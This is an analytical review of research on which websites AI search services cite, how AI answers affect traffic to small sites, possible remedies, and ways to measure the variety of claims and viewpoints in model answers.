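In the largest comparison, from the summer of 2025, Zhang, Ye and colleagues put 55,936 queries to six AI services and to ordinary Google and Bing (*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, 2025). Most of the queries were trending search terms and related questions. The AI answers linked to 4.3 pages on average, compared with 10.3 on the first page of ordinary results, and 82% of Grok's answers had no links. But of all the sites that turned up, 37% appeared only in AI search, 38% in both, and a quarter only in ordinary search.

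The 37% is less impressive than it looks, since six services will naturally find more sites than two, and Copilot alone supplied nearly half of the AI citations. Zhang and colleagues report a lower Gini index for all six AI services than for Google and Bing, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini and Grok, and for ChatGPT compared with Google. For the other three services, it could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore only weak evidence that AI search was less concentrated than ordinary search, and no evidence that it was more concentrated.

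It also compared the cited sites' popularity using Tranco, a public ranking of websites by traffic, where rank 1 is the most visited.

| Service | Median rank of cited sites |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google (ordinary) | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing (ordinary) | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

Every AI service except ChatGPT cited less popular sites than Google did, but three of the six cited more popular sites than Bing did. A site ranked 3,912th in the world is also hardly obscure. But Tranco ranked only about half of the cited sites, and the unranked ones are presumably the least visited, so both kinds of search probably cite less popular sites than these medians indicate.

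Kirsten and colleagues found a similar pattern in their September 2025 comparison. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the million most visited, compared with 81% to 86% for the five AI systems. Of the sites behind Google's AI Overviews, 53% were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing even from the top 100, so few people would have scrolled far enough to find them. But the median popularity rank of sites in Google's ordinary results was 2,352, three times as high as in the other study, so the choice of queries and method can matter more than the difference between AI and ordinary search.

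In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied only Google. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they ran 11,500 queries through ordinary search, AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, which newer models have since replaced. The queries included real searches, shopping questions and debate topics. The AI answers had slightly more sources on average, with 9.2 per query for AI Overviews and 9.7 for Gemini, compared with 8.8 for ordinary search.

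The AI systems drew on mostly different sources from Google's ordinary search results, though. The Jaccard similarity with those results was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini, or roughly three shared pages per query. AI Overviews and Gemini had even less in common with each other (0.11), although Google makes both. But on a sample of 100 queries, Google's and Bing's ordinary results overlapped less than Google's did with either AI system. People could always have found different sources by switching search engines, but few did.

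The thousand most visited sites supplied 37.8% of ordinary search results, 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9% of those in Gemini. The gap between ordinary search and AI Overviews was wider at the top of the list, where people look first. One of those sites came first for 53% of queries in ordinary search and 40% in AI Overviews.

Less popular sources aren't necessarily independent or specialized. Both AI systems cited government and educational institutions less than ordinary search did, and Google-owned pages more, especially YouTube. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that often appeared in the other two lists, and all of them block a Google crawler that sites can refuse if they don't want Gemini to use their content. The 21 include *Nature*, Wiley and ScienceDirect, which publish a large part of the world's scientific research. A minority expert position that appears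 mainly in such journals could easily be missing from an answer because of a publisher's business decision.

The AI results were also less stable. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same 100 queries twice simultaneously, the two lists of sources had a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Trivial wording changes, such as "what's" for "what is", altered the sources in AI Overviews considerably more than those in ordinary search. So a small site that is cited today may lose that citation even if the question's meaning stays the same.

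### Sources that get a link but little use

A link doesn't show how much an answer drew from the linked page. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11,000 real Google searches, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. It compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, run with and without web search.

For a sample of the answers, they measured how much each cited page had contributed:

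1. They split the answer into single factual statements.
2. They cut the text of every cited page into passages of about 100 words.
3. A language model estimated how likely each passage was to support each statement.
4. They compared each page's score with the average for all pages cited in the same answer.

Pages under 200 words scored 13 percentage points below average in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 18 points below in AI Overviews, while pages over 800 words scored 4 to 5 points above. Wikipedia scored 3 points above average in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 5 points above in AI Overviews. Forums and social media scored lowest, at 22 points below average in AI Overviews, so an answer that linked to Reddit had often used little from it.

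A long page contains more that an answer can use, so this may not be a bias against small sites. But a specialist's short, precise correction is at a disadvantage even after the system has found and cited it. The preference for Wikipedia shows up more in how much of its text answers use than in how often they link to it. Wikipedia appeared in Google's ordinary results for 81% of the queries, while GPT-4o-mini cited it for 49% and AI Overviews for 28%.

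*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the sources DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao listed never appeared in the text of the answer. Counting links can therefore overstate the range of sources behind such answers.

### Fewer words like "perhaps"

Huang and colleagues also counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews, which the study reports as 40% and 60% reductions in hedging. Such reductions would matter a great deal in answers about salt. "Eating very little salt may be harmful" fairly describes what the dissenters found, but without "may" the claim is false or at least unproven.

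The figures are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. The baseline is a model answering from memory, and a model that has just looked something up has less reason to hedge. GPT-4o-mini's answers also grew from 87 to 140 words when it searched, so each still contained about two tentative words. AI Overviews had fewer than one, but they come from a different company's model and are written much more tersely. Words that express certainty, such as "always", also became rarer, but by a smaller proportion.

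Huang and colleagues conclude that the answers sound more certain than their sources warrant. That may be true, but they didn't compare the hedging in an answer with the hedging in the pages it cites. A direct test would take sentences like the one about low salt intake and check whether the summary keeps the word "may".

### News

AI search relies heavily on a few outlets for news. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed about 366,000 citations from people's conversations with 12 AI search models between March and May 2025. News made up 9% of the citations.

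| Provider | News outlets cited | Share of news citations going to the top 20 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67% | 0.83 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 29% | 0.77 |
| Google | 881 | 32% | 0.69 |

Reuters alone received 23% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press another 12%. Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google even though its top 20 outlets get a smaller share of citations. Perplexity cites many more outlets, most of them only once or twice, and this unevenness raises the index, as with the ten little-known sites above.

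OpenAI's reliance on agencies may be less of a loss than it looks. Hundreds of newspapers reprint Reuters and Associated Press stories, so linking to the agency instead of a dozen reprints reduces the number of sites without reducing the reporting. The loss is greater when the agency's story displaces a local paper's own. The concentration affects many answers, because OpenAI's models cited news more often than the others did. ChatGPT still cited news more than Gemini or Google's AI tools in October 2026, according to *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’* (Constantin, 2026).

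Nielsen's *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* (May 2026) compares AI tools with older ways of reaching news in Britain. Nielsen used a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank that had put 100 invented news queries to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and AI Overviews. He calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, from each tool's ten most cited news brands. He then compared the results with 2017 figures for people who got their news through search, social media, news aggregators or by going directly to a site. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these. A French analysis he cites also found an HHI of around 0.20, his threshold for a highly concentrated market.

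Nielsen himself warns that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The 2017 figures come mostly from tracking what real people visited, while the AI figures come from queries researchers wrote. A hundred queries about national news will bring up national brands, but real readers also look up football results and the local council. The data sets are also nine years apart. Earlier studies that Yang cites found that ordinary search also favors a few news outlets, so some of the concentration probably predates AI. A better test would run the same news queries through AI search and ordinary search on the same day and compare the outlets' shares.

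### Who owns the service, and when one asks

Chinese-language services differ from one another even more than Western ones in how concentrated their citations are. In 2026, Zhen and colleagues put 614 queries to Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen, three times each, and collected 160,860 citations. The top site received 28.6% of all citations in the Doubao app and about 5% in DeepSeek. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, was 0.094 for the Doubao app and about 0.01 for DeepSeek.

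ByteDance owns both Doubao and the video platform Douyin, and the researchers trace the app's concentration to sites connected with Douyin. Google and YouTube show the same pattern. It may be more worrying than a preference for famous sites, because it gives the owner's content an advantage unrelated to quality. The researchers also found that the app and the website of the same service had only about half of their sites in common. They work for a firm that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, and many of their queries are about brands and products.

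The sources ChatGPT cites have changed repeatedly. Most of the evidence comes from marketing firms, which sell advice on how to get cited and so have an incentive to make every change sound urgent, but few others measure citations from week to week. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) reported that ChatGPT suddenly began citing Reddit and Wikipedia much less in September 2025. According to seoClarity, the share of ChatGPT answers with citations and the number of citations per answer both fell in March 2026 and were returning to their earlier levels by May.

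A larger change came in August. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) describes data from the tracking firm Promptwatch in which Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 86% within days, to about 0.5%. In Google's AI Overviews it fell by only 11%. Promptwatch cautioned that a fault in its data collection could explain part of the drop. But Brandlight's *The Direct Line* (2026) reports a related change between 9 and 16 August, when the share of ChatGPT's citations going to third-party pages fell in all five industries the firm tracked. In health insurance it fell from 70% to 50%. Pages published by the companies themselves or their competitors replaced the third-party pages.

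Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that by October government health agencies, research sites and regulators had climbed in the overall ranking of ChatGPT's most-cited American sites, while sites that explain a subject to general readers had fallen. Wikipedia has kept its lead. Ong (2026), in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, puts its share at 10.1% of citations to the top sites.

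*ChatGPT's top five health sources are government and hospital* (BrightEdge, 2026) found that ChatGPT cited the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 43% of the health questions BrightEdge tracked. Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube most often.

The move toward primary sources could help or hurt a reader who asks about salt. The reader is more likely to get the official limit from the agency that set it, and perhaps a link to a study. But a good explainer is often the only page that puts the official case and the dissenters' case side by side, and the move is away from those pages. Primary sources also aren't necessarily impartial, since they include a salt producer's page about its own product.

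Many people won't notice any of this, because ChatGPT didn't search the web for most of the free answers it gave to logged-out users, according to Southern. The answers those users get about salt depend on the model's training.

### Why the audits seem to disagree

*Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, May 2026) appears to contradict the finding that AI search cites a wide range of sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a Gini index of 0.68 for all the citations combined. For individual services, the index ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT.

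The researchers didn't put the questions to an ordinary search engine, so the 0.68 can't show whether AI search is more concentrated than ordinary search. It also can't be compared with the 0.83 for OpenAI's news citations, because those come from different questions and only one type of site. The index also depends on how many questions researchers ask, because each extra question adds a few more sites that are cited only once. ChatGPT can therefore have the highest index of four AI services in one study and a lower index than Google in another without either result being wrong.

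The answer also depends on whether one counts sites or citations. Of the 7,675 sites that AI search cited in the May study, 59% received a single citation, and together those sites received about 17% of all citations. The 25 most-cited sites, about 0.3% of the total, received 24%, more than all the single-citation sites combined.

The biggest source of confusion is probably the difference between counting sources in one answer and counting them across all answers. If a search engine showed the same ten famous sites for each of 100 questions, and an AI service cited three sites per answer without repeating any, the AI service would cite 300 sites in total and the search engine only ten. But a person who asked one question would get three sources from the AI service and ten from the search engine. Real systems are much less extreme, but Zhang and colleagues found the same combination of fewer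 links per answer and many additional sites overall.

Overlap also depends on whether a study compares sources query by query or across all queries. Grossman and colleagues compared the pages for each query and found an overlap of 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary search. Huang and colleagues compared the 100 sites that each of these systems cited most across all queries and found an overlap of 68%. Both systems use Wikipedia and YouTube very often, but rarely the same page for the same question.

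Finally, researchers don't always study what users see. Some type questions into the website, as Allaham and Diakopoulos did, and others use the company's programming interface (API), which is cheaper. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that the API and ChatGPT cited the same site more often than the same page. API-based studies are therefore more reliable on which sites a service favors than on which pages it cites.

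### Many sources, one view

None of these measures shows how many views an answer presents. If an assistant cites 15 small health sites that all copy the WHO's advice on salt, it scores very well on source diversity, but the reader gets one view. A single site can also contain more than one view. The NIH's website has official advice on sodium, but it also hosts PubMed, a public database that includes a summary of the PURE study. An audit that counts sites would record a link to either page as the same government source.

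A system can also read pages that disagree and report only one side. Kirsten and colleagues also used a language model to label each of Google's top ten results as yes, no or mixed for their yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain Spanish province borders another region. All ten results agreed for only 16% of the questions, but the AI systems took one side in 74% of their answers. Some of the variety among the results is surely noise, because the model labeled each page from its title and a short excerpt. Still, someone scanning the ten results would often have noticed that the answer wasn't obvious.

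Grossman and colleagues found something similar with 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. A third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, though some presented the other side further down. AI Overviews shared more sources with ordinary search on these questions than on any other type of query in the study.

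## What AI answers do to the traffic of small sites

An AI system can read a website without citing it, and even a citation may not bring the site any visitors. Suppose a dietitian runs her own site, with a page on salt that sets out both the official case and the dissenters' case. An assistant that draws on the page helps its users even if none of them click through to it. But publishers depend on advertising, subscriptions and their relationships with readers, according to an article in ProMarket, and the dietitian gets none of these without visits.

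In an invented example, Google sends her 10,000 visits a month and each thousand earns $20 from ads, so she makes $200. Hosting and journal access cost her $150 a month. If she loses 40% of the visits, her income drops to $120, and she has to pay $30 a month of her own money to keep the site up.

Some small sites don't depend on visits. The University of Warwick can keep its page of criticisms of the PURE study online even if few people read it, and the PURE researchers publish in journals. Lost traffic therefore threatens independent sites that explain dissenting views more than it threatens the views themselves.

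Experiments leave little doubt that Google's AI answers reduce visits to websites. Small sites seem to lose more than large ones, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Experiments with real Google users

In August 2026, Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa published a preregistered experiment with 1,100 people who used Google in their everyday browsing. According to a summary in *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026), removing AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's chatbot-style search) raised the share of searches that led to a click on an outside website by 8.8 percentage points. Giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points, and news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia all lost clicks.

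People who had only AI Mode also trusted Google's information less and were less satisfied. Some complained about the range of sources or had trouble reaching a particular website, and use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. But according to Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, the AI Mode condition lasted only a week. People may also dislike a chatbot more when researchers impose it on them than when they choose it.

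*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 1,065 Americans in January and February. Participants installed a browser extension that hid AI Overviews from one group and moved the other results up. It sent a second group to AI Mode for every search and left Google unchanged for a third. The researchers treat the AI Mode results as exploratory because so many people in that group dropped out or found workarounds.

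*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) gives the figures from a later version of the paper. Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches. On those searches, the group without overviews clicked through to websites 0.62 times on average and the group with them 0.37 times, a drop of 40%. The share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 73%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview, so the overviews almost certainly caused the difference.

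The two experiments agree closely. A rise of 19 points on 41% of searches comes to about 8 points across all searches, compared with the 8.8 that Wang and her colleagues found. Both measured clicks to all websites together, so neither shows how much small sites lost. Agarwal and Sen found the biggest losses among the top three ordinary results, and a little-known page in eighth place had few clicks to begin with.

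Google has argued that AI sends websites fewer but better clicks. In the experiment, though, people who reached a website stayed just as long with or without overviews. They also didn't report a better search experience with overviews. Overviews may still be useful, since someone who only wants the WHO's salt limit may save a few seconds and not think to mention it in a survey.

Citations brought little of the traffic back. Links inside the overview supplied about 7% of the outbound clicks on those searches, or one click for every 39 overviews. If an overview cites nine pages, about the average that Grossman and colleagues found, each page gets a click roughly once in 350 appearances. The rate was even lower in Pew Research Center's data from March 2025, when people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

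### Wikipedia's losses and Google's objection

Wikipedia, unlike most sites, publishes its traffic. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but didn't start launching them in the European Union until early 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) made use of this delay by comparing traffic to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with traffic to their German versions from December 2023 to December 2024.

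Average monthly visits from search engines to an English article fell from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 after it. Visits to the German articles fell too, from 624 to 557, and overviews can't easily explain that. The researchers therefore count only the extra English decline:

$$1 - \frac{3559/4222}{557/624} \approx 0.055.$$

Their exact estimate is 5.45%, or 4.82% with French articles as the comparison. They put the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

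Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger. If the whole decline came from them, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. But the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that affected English readers more than German ones after May 2024, such as faster growth in the use of ChatGPT. It also seems to depend on the method used. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites about 15% for English Wikipedia, which may come from an earlier draft.

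*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the referral metric. The metric counts visits from all external search engines together and doesn't record the reader's country. These weaknesses would mostly hide an effect of Google's overviews in the United States, not create one.

Google argues more broadly that studies like these rest on flawed methods or isolated examples, and that some sites gain while others lose. Business Today (2025) reported that Google released no detailed data when it made this argument in August 2025. The claim that some sites gain is plausible. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit communities received more comments after overviews arrived, perhaps because overviews link to Reddit so often. But Reddit is one of the largest sites in the world, so its gains are weak evidence of what happens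 to a site like the dietitian's.

### Large news sites and small publishers

The most visible figures are for news sites. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that American traffic to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. Starting in November 2024 exaggerates the trend, because there was a presidential election that month. The figures also include readers who came from social media or typed in the address, and they cover only large sites.

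Google search referrals to publishers fell by about 34% in a year, according to data from Chartbeat, another analytics firm, reported in Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers*. Small publishers lost about 60%, medium ones 47% and large ones 22%. The pattern fits the worry about small sites but doesn't establish that AI answers caused the losses, because changes to Google's ordinary rankings can also hit small publishers harder. Total traffic to publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, according to *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, so most of that traffic evidently didn't come from Google searches.

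UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study that followed people after they began using language models. Their visits to sites in the lowest quarter by traffic fell by 41.8%, while their visits to the top 500 sites didn't fall significantly. This is the closest thing to evidence about small sites, but the data seem to be from 2022 and 2023, before most users could search the web with ChatGPT. People also chose when to start using a chatbot, and whatever prompted them, such as a new job, could have changed their browsing too.

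People mostly find a small site while searching for something else, so if they stop searching, they have no other way to come across it. A famous site can keep its readers because they already know its name.

### Which sites get visits from ChatGPT

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) compares ChatGPT with Google using browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. Nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months. Some of the gap arises because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't require another website, such as writing a cover letter.

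The visits ChatGPT sent were spread more widely across sites than Google's. Their Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is lower when visits are less concentrated, was 0.0055, compared with 0.0191 for Google. Large sites such as Reddit, Amazon and TikTok got a smaller share of visits from ChatGPT than from Google, while academic publishers and reference sites got a larger share. This fits the earlier finding that AI search often cites less popular sites than Google does. Each household's visits were no more varied than before, so different households were probably visiting different specialist sites.

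This is less encouraging for the dietitian than it sounds. Advertising-funded sites' share of ChatGPT's referrals was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. ChatGPT also sent only 168,111 visits in total in these records, compared with 31.5 million from Google. Even a site whose share of ChatGPT's visits was ten times its share of Google's would have received about 19 visits from Google for each one from ChatGPT.

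According to Shi and colleagues, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. ChatGPT sent publishers 1.2 billion visits between September and November 2025, but AdExchanger says this wasn't enough to offset the traffic they had lost elsewhere.

People who start using ChatGPT may also search less on Google. In the same study, households' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when they started using ChatGPT regularly, then fell by about 39% after five to seven months. The researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused the fall. They also examined February 2025, when people without an account gained access to ChatGPT's web search. Overall, searches elsewhere didn't detectably change, but they fell by 36% among households that had searched little before.

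### Pages that get no credit

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured the "attribution gap" in AI systems' answers, which they define as the number of relevant pages a system visited minus the number it cited. They used about 14,000 answers to real users' questions from March and April 2025, along with each system's log of visited pages, and discarded citations that didn't match the log.

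| Model family | Median pages visited | Median pages cited | Answers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Google's Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

GPT-4o seems to have no gap, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs list only the pages the model ends up citing. If so, the real gap could be as large as Perplexity's. The study may overstate the gap for the other two companies, because it treats every page in the log as relevant. A system may open ten pages, find that six repeat the WHO's advice on salt, and reasonably cite only four.

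The size of the gap depends partly on design. Given the same question, some models added 0.45 citations for each extra page they visited, while others added only 0.19. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the gap could now be much larger or smaller. Zhen and colleagues' more recent count covers sources that an answer listed but never mentioned in its text, so users could at least see those sources.

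Even perfect attribution would add little to the dietitian's income, because so few people click on citations. It would help readers who want to check a claim, and it would let her see that an assistant is using her work, which she needs to know before she can ask for payment.

### Sudden drops in citations

A site that gets visitors from an assistant can't count on keeping them. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations collapsed within days in August. In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that citations of major publishers had fallen by as much as 90% while their Google rankings held steady. The stable rankings suggest that the drop came from a change at OpenAI rather than from worse articles. Google at least announces its largest ranking changes, known as core updates.

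Publishers have probably lost few visits to these drops so far, because chatbots supply less than 1% of their page views. They would lose many more if ChatGPT became a main route to the web. Large publishers can pay a tracking firm to spot such a drop, but a specialist whose visits from ChatGPT fall from five a month to one can't tell whether the cause is a change of policy or chance.

### Remedies and who gains from them

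Grossman and colleagues explain that, until recently, a site could stay out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google's search results altogether. Britain's competition authority proposed letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews while remaining in search results. MediaCat's *Study* reports that Google is testing such controls in Britain before a global release. It also reports a critic's objection that the controls give publishers no way to earn money from AI's use of their work.

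Radsch argues that letting publishers opt out one at a time will achieve little, and the experiment's figures support her. A hundred searches with an overview bring websites 37 clicks, of which two or three are on citations. A site that opts out alone gives up its share of those two or three and recovers almost none of the 25 clicks lost to the overview, because Google can still write the overview from other pages. If every site opted out, Google would have nothing to summarize and the 25 clicks would presumably return.

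Some sites may lose more by opting out. One that did so estimated that Google's AI features had been sending it 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*), though its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks afterward. A specialist site with the only good page on a topic has more bargaining power than its size suggests, because the AI overview would be worse without it. For a topic like salt, Google can easily use hundreds of other pages.

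Licensing, in which AI companies pay for content, favors large publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that many of them experimented with blocking AI companies' crawlers. A company that wants their archives has a reason to negotiate, but it has little reason to draw up a contract with a site it rarely uses. Radsch adds that the companies that take publishers' traffic also set the terms of payment.

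An automatic payment for each citation would avoid the contracts, but the sums would be small. If a company divided $1 million in proportion to the citations that Allaham and Diakopoulos counted, each of the many sites cited only once would get about $38, and the 25 most-cited sites would get an average of $9,600 each. The dietitian might earn more if payment depended on how much an answer used her page, since a specialist's page can supply most of the answer to an unusual question.

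Competition authorities could impose rules that protect a site without its owner having to act. In September 2025 an American judge declined to order Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products, because no publisher had testified. The European Commission, Britain, Brazil and India are now examining Google's AI search. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, but that law mainly covers risks and transparency, not payment.

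One possible rule would move the overview lower on the page. This might return some clicks, since Agarwal and Sen found that sites lost them mainly when the overview was at the top. Most of the returned clicks would go to the first three results, so small sites would benefit only when they rank that high.

Another possible rule would require Google to get permission before it uses a page in an AI answer. That would protect small sites whose owners have never heard of an opt-out. It could also leave their pages out of AI answers, because many owners would never respond. An assistant would then have to answer the salt question from sites that had agreed, such as health agencies, publishers with licensing deals and companies that sell salt substitutes.

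## How to measure which claims and viewpoints an answer covers

An assistant can cite 15 websites and still present only one view on salt, so some researchers count the claims or viewpoints in its answers. Most of their tests measure either how varied a model's answers are or how well they represent public opinion. No test seems to measure whether an assistant presents the positions that specialists hold on a scientific dispute, though such a test could be built mostly from existing ones.

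### Counting claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted the claims in 1.7 million answers that 27 language models gave on 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They define "epistemic diversity" as the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers, and they measure it in five steps.

1. They put 200 prompts about each topic to each model, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered once from memory and once with passages from web pages.
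2. A language model split the answers into single claims, about 70 million in all.
3. Another model grouped the claims that mean the same thing. Two claims match only if each implies the other, so a sentence and its negation belong to different groups, however similar their wording.
4. For each model and topic, they calculated a score called Hill–Shannon diversity from the size of the groups.
5. They corrected for how completely they had sampled each model.

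If $p_i$ is the share of all claims that fall into group $i$, Hill–Shannon diversity is the exponential of the entropy:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The exponential of Shannon entropy measures how varied a model's claims are. Ecologists use it to compare the variety of species in different places. The result is an effective number of claims, meaning the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Suppose a model makes four different claims about salt, one accounting for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each. The entropy is 0.94, and $e^{0.94}$ is about 2.6 effective claims. With four equal shares, the score would be 4. A plain count would give four in both cases, even though 70% of the first model's claims are the same.

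Rare claims add very little to this score. If 99% of a model's claims about salt gave the official limit and 1% gave the PURE researchers' view, the score would be 1.06 effective claims. If the model dropped the researchers' view entirely, the score would fall by only 0.06, to 1.

The correction in the last step matters because a repetitive model soon runs out of new things to say, while a varied one keeps producing them. Comparing the same number of claims from each would make the gap look too small. Wright and colleagues therefore estimate what share of a model's output the sample represents:

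$$V = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,f_1^2}{n\,\big(2f_2 + (n-1)f_1\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of claims, $f_1$ the number of groups with a single claim and $f_2$ the number with exactly two. With 1,000 claims, 100 groups of one and 50 groups of two, $V$ is about 90%. Roughly nine in ten of the model's next claims would then repeat something already in the sample. The researchers discarded claims from the better-sampled models until all had the same $V$.

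### More varied than before, but less than search

Between late 2022 and 2025, answers from new models became more varied in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Alibaba's Qwen. The largest gains between generations came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. This is good evidence against the worry that each new model gives less varied answers than the last. It doesn't test knowledge collapse itself, which also depends on what people read and write afterward.

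GPT-5 scored highest among the models, with 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top 40 Google results scored 3,110, or 18.7% more. The researchers regard that gap as a minimum because they sampled the search results less completely than the models. But no reader reads 40 web pages or 200 answers about democracy, so the gap applies to what the public as a whole might come across. Someone who opens two links could easily find less variety than in one long answer.

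Retrieval raised the models' average score from about 940 to about 1,600, but Hu and colleagues found in DIVERGE that ordinary RAG added no variety. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference. Hu's team asked the same question ten times, while Wright and colleagues used 200 different prompts and shuffled the passages, so the model often read something new. Topics from the United States gained more from retrieval than those from most other countries, probably because the searches ran from an American location.

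Small models had about 220 more effective claims than medium-sized ones, and large models had about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so return to the same material. Errors could also explain part of the difference, because small models tend to get more facts wrong and each new error counts as another claim. Nobody checked whether the claims were true, so a model that occasionally recommended lemons as a cancer treatment would score higher than an otherwise identical one that never did.

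The researchers also compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages, for topics from eight countries. For five countries, the answers reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and the reverse was true for none. Someone who asks in English may therefore never see a view that specialists have argued mainly in another language.

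GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, and several generations have followed, so the gap with search may have closed or widened. The researchers also chose topics with a reasonably developed Wikipedia article, which leaves out the obscure subjects where little-known sources matter most.

A more serious limitation is that the score doesn't measure how many views each answer presents. Twelve answers about salt that each present the same four views score exactly 4, and so do twelve that each present only one of the four, with each view appearing three times. Companies' training methods seem to have moved models toward answers that present several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that an apparent loss of diversity after such training was largely due to models dropping unhelpful material and combining into one longer answer what they would previously have spread over several.

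### Counting only valid answers

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, use the same term for the range of valid answers a model gives. If $A$ is the set of valid answers to a question and $A'$ the set the model produces, its coverage is

$$\frac{|A \cap A'|}{|A|}.$$

A false claim adds nothing to this figure, which removes the main defect of counting all claims.

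Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but when the researchers asked leading models for a proof ten times each, the models gave only Euclid's. When the researchers asked for something about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists. They named Einstein most often.

The 6% is low partly because 100 answers about one person each can cover at most a tenth of a list of 1,000. The preference for Einstein is better evidence that the model's answers lack variety. One essay on Einstein is fine, but if a class of thirty students all asked an assistant, their teacher would get thirty of them.

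Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and separated what a model says by default from what it can say on request. To measure the default, they repeated the same prompt in new conversations. They then tried three ways of asking for more:

- They started a new conversation each time and listed the names the model had already used, with an instruction to avoid them.
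- They stayed in one conversation and kept asking for a different person.
- They asked for ten different responses at once.

By default, ten answers contained between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. Every model gave more names when asked again in the same conversation, given a list of names to avoid, or asked for ten at once. Asking again, which ordinary users might well do, worked about as well as listing names to avoid and better than asking for ten. In the most extreme case, a model's default answers contained 1% as many valid names as the researchers could get by excluding earlier names a hundred times.

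Repeatedly asking for more answers also produced errors. Qwen 2.5, a small model, gave invalid names 71% of the time when prompted this way. It gave a quotation from Aristotle when asked for a well-known woman philosopher.

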